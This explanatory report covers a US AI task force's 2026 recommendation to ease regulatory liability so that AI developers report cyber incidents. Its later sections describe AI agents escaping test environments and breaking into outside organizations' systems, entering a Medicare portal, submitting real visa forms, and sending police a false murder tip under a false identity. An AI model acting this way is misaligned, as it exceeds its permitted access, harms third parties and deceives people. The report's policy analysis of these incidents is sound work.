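# The Trump AI task force's recommendation to ease cyber-incident liability for AI companies

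## The task force and the kinds of liability at stake

The Super Intelligence Force is a group of senior US officials that President Donald Trump formed in the autumn of 2026 to coordinate the federal government's work on artificial intelligence (AI). The name comes from Trump's preferred term for the technology. On November 12, 2026, task force officials recommended that federal agencies limit companies' liability for cyber incidents, hoping that more companies would report them, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

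A cyber incident is an event that compromises a computer system or its data. A person can cause one, and so can an AI agent, which is an AI model that carries out tasks by acting on computer systems. By late September, several AI developers, the companies that build and train the models, had disclosed such incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then got into other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

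A developer in that position has a reason to keep quiet, because anything it tells the government may later become evidence against it. The officials want to weaken that incentive. How much they can do so depends on whether agencies must follow the task force's recommendations and how much of a developer's legal exposure federal agencies control.

### The Accord and the task force

On September 29, 2026, Trump hosted the heads of the largest AI companies for lunch at the White House. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently called on leading firms to slow down, and OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (2026). Trump promised that the government would not hold the technology back. He told reporters that the companies understood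 they had to police themselves, and added that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI, all of that." His case for doing without new rules thus relied partly on existing law enforcement.

The lunch produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page agreement that Trump published on Truth Social, his social media platform. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

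Mascellino describes four layers of controls that the signers said companies should put in place for frontier models, the most capable ones. The first is internal controls that track what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and after release. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes an assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the problems are fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

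The Accord is not legally binding and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". The first official deadlines, for four of its goals, came only on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). As Mascellino describes the Accord, problems are reported to the company's own board, but none of the four layers requires a company to tell the government or the owner of a system that its agent has entered. A developer could apparently comply with the whole Accord without disclosing an incident outside the company.

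The task force followed within days. Some accounts, including 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, date its creation to the end of September. Trump announced it on Sunday, October 4, in another Truth Social post. Its chair is Jay Clayton, who in August became Director of National Intelligence, the official who oversees the US intelligence agencies. Clayton knows corporate liability from the government's side. Edwards noted in *Trump Forms 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) that he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and later served as US attorney for the Southern District of New York.

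Three other officials lead the group with him. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection and competition agency. Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce. In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) calls Michael a vice chair, and Ferguson and Kupor presumably hold the same rank. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

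The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. Gold reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) that this started a 120-day window. Counting from that day, the window closes on February 12, 2027. Clayton has said the 120 days are for producing a report on the risks and opportunities of AI, with recommendations on the federal government's role. At the same meeting, the leaders agreed to commission a separate study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure (sectors such as banking and energy, whose failure would endanger the public or the economy), biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

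Under its charter, the panel is to review the channels through which the government currently learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents. According to Stan, Michael is assigned to build a reporting system that would give the government early warning from the AI labs. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run a working group on the Accord.

### Whether the task force can give orders

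All the public evidence indicates that the task force is an advisory body. Its charter, reported by The Wall Street Journal and relayed in Insurance Journal's *Trump Names Intelligence Chief Clayton as AI Czar, to Head Task Force* (2026), directs the panel to review risks and reporting mechanisms and to "recommend" ways of strengthening the federal response "under existing authorities". A group with that mandate cannot suspend a regulation, close an investigation or tell an independent commission which cases to drop. Trump created the task force with a social media post, and The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted at the time that he had not said what powers it would have. The executive order he signed on the day of the Accord only directs agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to the White House, the task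 force's first meeting did not take up any new laws or rules.

The task force's leaders have sometimes taken a firmer tone than advisers usually do. In October they told AI companies to report incidents promptly and warned that delay "will not be tolerated", but they didn't specify the consequences.

Some of the task force's four leaders do hold real power through their regular jobs. Ferguson, the FTC chairman, matters most here. Days after the companies signed the Accord, the FTC signaled that it might take legal action against AI companies over product safety, according to 金融界. The commission decides by vote, but Ferguson has a large say as chairman. The other three leaders run offices that do not ordinarily bring cases against companies over data breaches. Neither the SEC nor the Justice Department has anyone among the four. The Justice Department is connected to the task force through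 a group it set up in November to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes that group as the department's main link to Clayton's task force. A recommendation that Trump adopts as his own instruction carries far more weight with a department head than anything the task force issues under its own name.

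### One break-in and who could act on it

Even an agency that follows the advice fully can give up only its own claims. To see what other claims remain, suppose a developer gives an AI agent a hacking exercise. The test environment should be sealed, but someone has misconfigured it, so the agent can reach the internet. Without anyone at the developer intending it, the agent guesses a password, enters a retailer's server, and copies the records of 50,000 customers.

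**Regulatory liability** is exposure to penalties, orders or lawsuits from a government agency. The FTC is the federal agency most likely to act against the developer. Its main statute, the Federal Trade Commission Act, prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. If the developer had told the public that its tests ran in isolation, and they did not, the FTC could call that deceptive. Signing the Accord might count against a company in the same way, because even a voluntary promise can mislead people who rely on it. To show unfairness, the FTC would have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused or was likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition did not outweigh it. If the developer is publicly traded, the SEC could ask whether it told investors about the incident truthfully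 and on time.

The retailer is the victim of the break-in, but the FTC could also pursue it for protecting 50,000 customer records with a guessable password. Relief for "companies after a cyber incident" might therefore cover the developer whose agent got in, the business whose server it entered, or both, and these are quite different policies.

**Private liability** is exposure to lawsuits for damages by the people or companies harmed. The retailer could sue the developer for the cost of investigating the intrusion, repairing its systems and notifying its customers. The customers could also sue, probably in a class action, and might name the retailer as well as the developer. Negligence is the natural claim because it requires only that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. But many states restrict negligence suits over purely financial losses,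 and in federal court customers must show a concrete injury, which is hard if nobody has misused their data.

The retailer could also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, if it meets certain conditions, such as losses of at least $5,000 within a year. But most of the law's prohibitions apply only to someone who intentionally or knowingly accesses a computer without authorization. Courts have little precedent for deciding whether a developer intentionally accessed a server when its agent did so against everyone's wishes. An FTC promise of leniency would not stop any of these suits. It might even make them easier, because a company that reports an incident creates a record that plaintiffs' lawyers will try to obtain.

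**Criminal liability** means prosecution, with fines for a company and possibly prison for individuals. The FBI would investigate and the Justice Department would decide whether to charge. The same hacking statute and the same difficulty about intent apply, but prosecutors would have to prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt. A charge looks unlikely in the example. It would be more likely if employees saw the agent inside the retailer's server and let it continue, or if they lied to federal investigators or destroyed logs afterward. Because a cover-up can be a crime even when the break-in was an accident, criminal law gives a developer some reason to be truthful once investigators call, but much less reason to report the incident voluntarily.

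**State law** imposes further duties. Every state requires businesses to notify residents after a breach of certain personal information, such as Social Security numbers. In the example, that duty falls mainly on the retailer, which holds the records but may not know about the break-in unless the developer tells it. State attorneys general enforce these laws in most states. They can also act against the developer under their states' consumer protection statutes, which often resemble the FTC's. Some states have also written rules specifically for AI developers. California passed a law in 2025 that requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. The law defines these incidents largely in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so the copying of retail records might well not qualify.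 States also have their own hacking laws and prosecutors, and a lenient policy at a federal agency does not bind state officials.

### Enforcement discretion and safe harbors

Enforcement discretion is an agency's power to choose which violations it pursues. No agency has the staff to pursue them all, and since the Supreme Court decided *Heckler v. Chaney* in 1985, courts have mostly declined to review decisions not to act. An agency can announce its choice in advance, for instance by publishing a policy that it won't seek penalties from companies that report an incident within a set number of days. Such a policy is quick to adopt and needs no vote in Congress.

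The weakness of a lenient policy is that the conduct remains unlawful and the agency can reverse the policy. Federal law generally allows five years for seeking civil penalties, so a company that admits a violation under the policy may face different officials while it can still be penalized.

A safe harbor is a rule that protects a company from a stated kind of liability if it meets stated conditions. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, for example, a website that hosts users' uploads owes no damages for its users' copyright infringement if it promptly takes the material down once the copyright owner complains and meets other conditions. Because Congress wrote that protection into a statute, it applies to lawsuits by private plaintiffs as well as officials, and a new administration cannot withdraw it on its own. An agency can write a safe harbor into its own regulations,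 but without authority from Congress such a rule would cover only the agency's own cases, and private plaintiffs could still sue.

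## What officials recommended on November 12

Senior officials attended a closed task force meeting at the White House on Thursday, November 12, 2026. Task force officials recommended that agencies ease their cyber liability policies to encourage AI companies to report critical incidents, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026), a Bloomberg article reprinted in Insurance Journal. The officials urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer.

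The officials justified the recommendation by saying that the standards agencies have used to decide when to act after a cyber incident may be out of date. They said these standards may also have a "chilling effect", meaning that fear of legal trouble keeps companies from sharing important information.

The advice concerned only regulatory liability, so private lawsuits and state investigations could go ahead as before. It is not clear what a "limit" would mean. An agency could cap the penalties it seeks or raise its standard for opening a case. The officials' complaint about outdated standards for taking action suggests the latter. 金融界 uses a Chinese phrase for an upper limit on liability, which sounds more like a cap, but its article closely follows Bloomberg's, so the phrase probably reflects only how a translator understood the English.

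The officials also discussed topics other than liability. According to 金融界, Clayton said more companies might join the Accord and that he was still working with its signers on common industry standards. Michael described the incident-reporting rules he is drawing up with AI companies. Cairncross, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, discussed testing models before release. The National Security Agency and a Commerce Department center carry out this testing under a voluntary scheme that dates from June. Kupor and Cairncross spoke about defending critical infrastructure and government systems against AI-driven attacks.

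Ferguson, the FTC chairman, also attended. 金融界 lists no attendees from the SEC or the Justice Department, so it is unclear whether either agency heard the recommendation directly.

Eastland called the recommendation a turnaround. A month earlier, in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) had described the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety. The task force's October warning to developers was consistent with that description.

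### Where Bloomberg and Reuters differ

Bloomberg's account of the recommendation comes from one administration official, who asked not to be named because the meeting was not public. The news outlet Semafor had reported the meeting earlier, as Eastland acknowledged. The Chinese article traces back to the same official, so it is not an independent source.

A single official's account of a meeting may be accurate, but an official who favors a proposal may describe it as more settled than the others present thought it was, and nobody outside the meeting can check the wording. The 12-month period is specific, so the official probably didn't make it up. The description of who would benefit is less certain, because Reuters received a different one.

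Reuters based its story on a statement by an administration spokesperson, the nearest thing to an official readout of the meeting. The Express Tribune carried the story as *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). According to the statement, the members discussed options for encouraging critical infrastructure providers to report vulnerabilities and attacks "without fear of legal consequences". In a different part of the statement, Michael reports progress on national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share information about cybersecurity. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) also treats these as separate ideas, with standards for the developers and legal protection for banks, energy firms and emergency services.

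The two accounts also differ on how far the officials went. Bloomberg reported that they recommended a policy and urged agencies to adopt it, while the spokesperson said they discussed options. The spokesperson gave no time limit, and "legal consequences" is broader than "regulatory liability" because it also covers customer lawsuits. An administration might well prefer the milder description in public, particularly if agents from the AI companies it proposed to protect had recently broken into other organizations' systems.

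On Bloomberg's reading, the relief would go to companies whose own products cause incidents, such as the developer in the retailer example. The government would gain information that often only the developer has, because it holds the logs of what its agent did. The FTC's decision would matter most. The relief would be very hard to defend politically, since officials would be sparing the company that caused the harm.

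Reuters reads the relief as going to the victims of attacks, such as banks or power companies. Many of these companies answer to regulators who specialize in their industry. Banks must tell their federal regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours, and power companies can face fines for breaking mandatory cybersecurity standards. Relief for them would therefore have to come from many agencies, and the FTC would play a smaller part. The reports would also contain different information, because a power company can describe what an intruder did on its network but may not know whether an AI agent was involved, whose agent it was or why it escaped.

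If Reuters' reading is right, the recommendation would therefore do little to encourage companies to disclose the kind of incident that led Trump to create the task force. A developer whose agent had accidentally accessed a retailer's server would gain nothing from a promise to protect banks and power companies. It would still face Michael's reporting standards, and perhaps some pressure to follow them.

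Both accounts may be accurate. Officials could have recommended relief for any company that reports a cyber incident, with the unnamed official stressing AI companies and the spokesperson stressing critical infrastructure. Eastland's article is consistent with this. Its opening identifies AI companies as the ones officials want to hear from, but the advice it attributes directly to the official concerns "cyber episodes" and mentions no industry.

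### What the December memo adds

Neither Bloomberg nor Reuters mentioned a written recommendation from the November meeting. On Monday, December 7, the White House issued a memo on the same subject to federal agencies. It instructs them to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting, as Geller (2026) reported in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*. They must then take any lawful measures needed to encourage companies to share information voluntarily with the government and each other.

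The memo includes the 12-month period that Bloomberg reported and the emphasis on critical infrastructure that Reuters reported, so both outlets were likely describing an early version of the same plan. Clayton called the memo a message to "the owners and operators of our nation's critical infrastructure and other sectors", according to The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information* (2026). AI developers would presumably fall under "other sectors", a much less prominent place than they had in Bloomberg's account of November 12.

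The memo also makes it clearer what a company would have to do. In November, neither account established whether agencies should go easier on every company after a cyber incident or only on those that report one. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company that comes forward about an incident could receive protection from the resulting legal exposure, but would still have to fix the vulnerability and strengthen its defenses. iNews24's *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응* (2026), a South Korean article based on Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the report must be voluntary and must serve to repair or prevent harm. This is conditional relief, meaning that only companies that report an incident receive protection. The agencies still have to propose the terms, which could vary widely.

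It is also unclear which agencies must act. Geller describes the memo's recipients as regulatory agencies, while Stan describes them as executive agencies, a term that might not include the FTC and the SEC because Congress set them up as independent commissions. If the memo does not cover those two, or they decide that it does not, an AI developer gains little from it.

It is also unclear which reports would count as "voluntary." The memo includes incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, but the law requires them to disclose some others. A developer that reports a critical safety incident to California because state law requires it has not volunteered that information, and might not qualify for relief when it sends the same report to Washington. Eastland also describes the task force's October warning as telling developers that they are required to report, which would make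 it hard for officials to treat a report as voluntary in December. A company's lawyers would want an agency to resolve this in writing before they hand anything over.

Reports differ on what the 12 months refer to. On November 12, according to Eastland's source, the period was how long agencies should limit liability. The News International similarly wrote that the memo covers the next year. In Stan's account, agencies are to spend the 12 months encouraging companies to share. According to iNews24, agencies have 12 months to prepare their measures. If so, some relief might not exist until December 2027.

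If the period does limit the relief itself, someone still has to decide which events must fall within it. The agent might enter the retailer's server in month 11 and the developer discover it in month 13. Or the developer might report in month 11 and an agency open a case in month 20. Relief for every report received during the 12 months, however late the case, would protect companies far more than relief only for cases agencies would have brought in that time, because agencies often take longer than 12 months to investigate. No published account specifies which version officials have in mind, or whether a company could use the relief for an incident that took place before November 12.

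The News International describes the memo as a stopgap in case Congress fails to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies when they share information about threats.

### The chilling-effect argument

The officials' argument for relief depends on the assumption that companies stay quiet about incidents the government doesn't know about because reporting them would give an agency evidence for a case. It also depends on companies reporting if the agency promises leniency, and on the government being able to use what it learns to warn others or stop the next attack.

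Much of this is plausible for AI developers. They monitor their agents, so they often have the best records of an escape. A warning about one developer's faulty test environment could lead another to check its own.

The recommendation's main weakness is its assumption that companies stay quiet because they fear agencies. Reuters noted that OpenAI and other firms often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Fear of regulators would explain that pattern, but so would slow detection, embarrassment, worry about losing customers, or fear of private lawsuits. Leniency from the FTC would not address those other causes.

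Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents by late September without any promise of relief, so regulatory liability did not stop all disclosure. This is weaker evidence against the officials' position than it looks, because outsiders see only the incidents that companies chose to disclose or failed to hide, and cannot count the rest.

The claim that enforcement standards are outdated is a separate issue, and its strength depends heavily on who would get the relief. Eastland's source did not explain what has changed, but an official quoted in Stan's article on the memo hinted at an explanation, saying that AI has changed the threat environment. If attackers with AI can now get past defenses that used to be adequate, a break-in is weaker evidence that the victim was careless, and a regulator who treats it as a sign of negligence will punish some companies that took every reasonable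 precaution. That is a decent argument for going easier on a hospital or a bank.

It is a poor argument for being more lenient with a developer whose own agent broke out. In the retailer example, the break-in began with the developer's mistake in setting up a test. Better AI makes that mistake more dangerous, so if anything the developer should take more care. Officials can still argue that leniency is justified because it helps them learn about the mistake, but that depends entirely on whether leniency gets developers to report.

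### When hiding an incident is cheaper

Simple arithmetic shows when that claim holds. Suppose a developer has discovered an incident that nobody else knows about, and it will do whatever costs it less on average. In this example, which uses invented figures, an agency that learns of the incident will fine the company $10 million, and private lawsuits will cost it $5 million. If the company hides the incident and someone discovers it, the company pays both amounts plus a $10 million penalty for the concealment. The chance of discovery is 30%.

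Reporting the incident costs the company 15 in total for the fine and the lawsuits. Hiding it costs 7.5 on average, with a 30% chance of paying 25 and a 70% chance of paying nothing. The company therefore hides it. This is the chilling effect, and to this extent the officials' reasoning is sound.

If the agency waives the fine only for companies that report, the company will report. Reporting costs 5, because only the lawsuits remain. Hiding still costs 7.5, because a company that gets caught pays for the lawsuits and the fine.

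If the agency instead waives the fine for every company, whether it reports or not, reporting still costs 5, but the expected cost of hiding also falls. A company that gets caught now pays 15, made up of 5 for the lawsuits and 10 for the concealment. With a 30% chance of getting caught, hiding costs 4.5 on average, so the company goes back to hiding. The general waiver cuts the advantage of hiding from 7.5 to 0.5, which might sway a company that was already close to reporting, but in this example the agency gives up its fine and gets no report in return.

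Suppose the private lawsuits would cost 15 instead of 5, perhaps because the agent copied medical records. The company then hides the incident even if the agency waives the fine only for companies that report, because reporting costs 15 and hiding costs 30% of 35, or 10.5.

| What the agency does | Cost of private suits | Cost of reporting | Average cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
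| Offers no relief | 5 | 15 | 7.5 | Hide |
| Waives the fine only for companies that report | 5 | 5 | 7.5 | Report |
| Waives the fine for every company | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | Hide |
| Waives the fine only for companies that report | 15 | 15 | 10.5 | Hide |

With the other figures unchanged, conditional relief works as long as private suits cost less than about 8.6, but a waiver for everyone requires them to cost less than about 4.3. No one knows how much private suits usually cost after an AI agent's break-in, because courts have little experience with them.

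Officials spoke of limiting liability, which may mean reducing fines without waiving them. In the example, the company would report only if the fine for reporting fell below 2.5, a cut of more than three-quarters, and companies that hide incidents still faced the full 10. If the agency lowered the fine equally for all companies, even a fine of zero would not lead the company to report, because hiding would still cost it slightly less.

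The company also has to believe the promise of conditional relief. If it sees more than a 25% chance that different officials will later impose the fine of 10 anyway, the expected cost of reporting rises above 7.5 and hiding the incident is cheaper again. A company could easily have that much doubt, because the policy lasts only 12 months and agencies can reverse it, while the period for seeking penalties is five years.

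In theory, threats can produce the same result as relief. Without relief, the company would report if the chance of discovery rose above 60%, or if the extra penalty for concealment rose from 10 to more than 35. The October warning suggested this approach, although officials named no penalty and no way of finding hidden incidents. The warning does not necessarily conflict with the November recommendation. Conditional relief only persuades the company because a cover-up still risks a larger penalty, so an agency that forgives companies that report should keep threatening those that don't. Eastland's word "turnaround" fits best if officials meant to go easier on all companies, whether or not they report.

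Real companies will not follow this arithmetic exactly. A cautious company may report even when hiding an incident is cheaper on average, because it would rather pay a known amount than risk a much larger one. Some executives will report because they think it is right, while others will stay silent to protect the company's reputation, whatever the agencies offer. The example also assumes that reports are public, so reporting makes the private suits certain.

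That last assumption matters most for what agencies could do. If the agency could keep the report confidential, the people harmed would sue only if they found out some other way, which again has a 30% chance. Even in the hardest case, where private suits cost 15, the company would then report, because on average reporting under conditional relief would cost it 4.5 and hiding would cost it 10.5. But the agency would get the company to report by keeping the retailer and its customers from learning who had taken their data.

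## Late disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and the October order to report

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their AI agents had acted without permission on other organizations' systems or websites. Several of those organizations had noticed nothing until the developer told them, often months later. The officials who recommended relief in November assumed that fear of regulators keeps companies quiet. The disclosure dates offer a partial test of that assumption, because a promise of leniency mainly affects how long a company waits to report an incident after discovering it.

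| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told the victim or government | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | July | July 21 or earlier | July 21 or earlier | July 21 |
| Anthropic's models and three organizations | From April | July 24 | July 27 | July 30 |
| OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal (Australian time) | June 19 | August 12 or earlier | September 10 | September 24 |
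| Anthropic's model and US visa forms | May and August | Unclear | October 8 | October 9 |
| Anthropic's model and Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 |

### How the incidents came to light

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post based on press reports and OpenAI's own account, dates the incident to July, which would mean OpenAI disclosed it within three weeks. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI later published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation.

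The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The company began the review on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude, during a hacking exercise, reached the internet and got into the systems of real organizations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic notified the three organizations on July 27, although it could not immediately reach one of them. The other two had not detected the activity.

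OpenAI searched its past tests and training runs as well, and by August 12 its security team had written up an incident from June. An internal agent assigned to research medical spending had entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. On September 10 it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. These dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of messages that the government tabled in parliament.

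The Australian government then added to the delay. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the security flaw on September 15, but the prime minister's office did not learn of the incident until nine days after the email. The government had made the breach public by September 24, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported it.

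Anthropic's October disclosures involved milder conduct. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It sent one incomplete visa application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

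Anthropic told the State Department on October 8, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), which relays reporting by Axios. That was more than four months after the first application. Aydogan gives no date for Anthropic's discovery, so it is unclear from the article how much of that time passed before the company knew.

During an automated test on July 18, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, posing as someone who might know about the case. The police website filed the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered it on September 28 and alerted the police on October 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police found no sign of a breach but called the delay "unacceptable". They had not known about the tip until Anthropic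 contacted them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

### Why the companies took so long

Late detection explains most of the delay in the cases with known dates. The Philadelphia police heard about the false tip after 81 days, and Anthropic itself did not know about it for the first 72. Services Australia heard about its incident after 83 days, up to 54 of which passed before OpenAI wrote it up. In the earliest of Anthropic's break-ins, notice came at least 88 days after the event but only three days after the company identified it.

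If a promise of leniency had led each company to report an incident on the day it discovered it, the reports would have come about three days earlier in Anthropic's July cases, nine days earlier in Philadelphia and 29 days or a little more earlier in Australia. This estimate is generous because it assumes that fear of regulators caused the whole delay after discovery.

Anthropic attributed its late discovery of the break-ins to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment. The test machines had been left connected to the internet, and neither company knew. Anthropic said that real-time monitoring and a more thorough review of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Companies have to pay for such monitoring regardless of what regulators promise.

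In the Medicare case, OpenAI says it waited after discovery because it wanted to finish its internal review and give the Australian agencies a detailed account. It has since accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Anthropic's conduct in July suggests that OpenAI did not have to wait. Anthropic notified the affected organizations within three days, published what it knew on July 30, and promised to update the account if details changed.

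OpenAI did not give legal risk as the reason for its decision, and the tabled messages, as Information Age describes them, contain no evidence of it. Legal caution may still have played some part, since lawyers often want the full facts before a company admits anything, and it is hard to tell from outside whether an investigation is careful or defensive. Even if legal risk was the reason, the victim was a foreign government, so American agencies could have promised not to pursue OpenAI but could not have waived any liability under Australian law.

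Some of the other delays have no published explanation. The accounts of the Philadelphia case do not explain the nine days between discovery and notice, although that gap is not obviously unreasonable for a company handling several incidents at once. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Fischer and Presta do not report why it waited.

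Companies also have good reasons to tell the public less than they tell victims. Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), left out the names of the affected organizations and some details. Anthropic said this was at the organizations' request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. Officials who want more reports need to decide whether they mean reports to the government, to victims or to the public.

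The dates could understate the role of fear of legal consequences in two ways. A company worried about what it might have to admit could put off examining its logs, so some late detection may be deliberate. And nearly all the discovery dates come from the companies, which look better if they discovered an incident recently. For example, OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by August 12, so someone there may have known earlier.

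Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, mention additional incidents identified by outside researchers that allegedly involved OpenAI-linked agents. Fear of legal consequences would be most likely to show up in cases like these, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company is hiding an incident or has not noticed it.

The events of July support the officials' view that information about one incident helps others deal with the next. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find three break-ins of its own within three days. It also led OpenAI to discover the Medicare breach through its own review.

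### The October 9 statement

On October 9, the day Anthropic published its report, the four leaders of the task force responded with a statement. "Companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models," they said, and then act quickly to repair any harm. According to Aydogan, they described this as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. They warned against late notice, inadequate fixes and failure to take responsibility, but did not say how they would enforce the demand.

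*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the statement a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. The statement was also the task force's first action, and came six days before its first official meeting.

Anthropic had approached the State Department on its own initiative about an incident that had caused little harm and that the department had not publicly complained about. The next day, the task force used the disclosure as the occasion for a public threat. Another developer with a minor incident in its logs might reasonably have concluded that reporting it would bring trouble. There is no evidence that any company held back for this reason, but the November recommendation would make sense as an attempt to correct that impression.

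### Whether companies had a legal duty to report

No general federal law backed the task force's statement that companies "must" report. Three weeks before the statement, Merken and Scarcella had explained that no broad US requirement makes developers publicly disclose dangerous model behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm. Fischer and Presta wrote on November 30, seven weeks after the statement, that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts, so the statement had evidently not created a duty.

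A president can sometimes base such a demand on an existing statute. In 2023, President Joe Biden used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to order developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Neither Aydogan nor Eastland mentions comparable authority for the October statement.

Narrower disclosure duties exist, but most of the incidents seem to fall outside them. SEC rules give a publicly traded company four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once it decides the incident is material, meaning important to investors. Anthropic was still preparing to sell shares to the public in October, so the rules did not yet apply to it. State breach laws apply when certain personal information is exposed, and most of the reported attacks by AI agents exposed none. Federal statutes for healthcare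 and finance have similar triggers.

State laws on AI developers come closer, but their thresholds are high. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance think tank GovAI. New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect at the start of 2027 and require reports within 72 hours, rather than California's usual 15 days. But these laws use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met it. The shorter deadline may therefore not apply to similar breakouts.

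As written, the European Union's AI Act imposes a broader duty. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident, but the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Lawyers can still dispute whether OpenAI had to report it, because the Act's definition of a serious incident refers to death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

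American officials could still have acted on the October threat under other laws, such as the FTC's ban on deceptive practices. The Justice Department could argue that a developer recklessly allowed its system to commit a crime. But legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may not be strong enough for the government to hold anyone accountable for what AI agents do. A developer's lawyer could therefore have read the statement as a sign that regulators were paying attention, but not as a new rule.

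The statement also did not define when a report is late. Hoefer points out that the delay in the Philadelphia case can be counted in at least three ways. Anthropic's notice came 81 days after the false tip but nine days after the discovery. A company cannot report what it doesn't know, so a rule would normally count from discovery, but such a rule is easiest on companies that monitor their agents badly. Counting from the event would push companies to monitor better, but it would also punish a company that discovers an old incident and comes forward, as Anthropic did in July.

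### Michael's reporting process and the voluntary practices

The task force demanded reports before it had designed a process for receiving them. According to Stan, it gave that job to Michael on October 15, and the system is to cover breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules).

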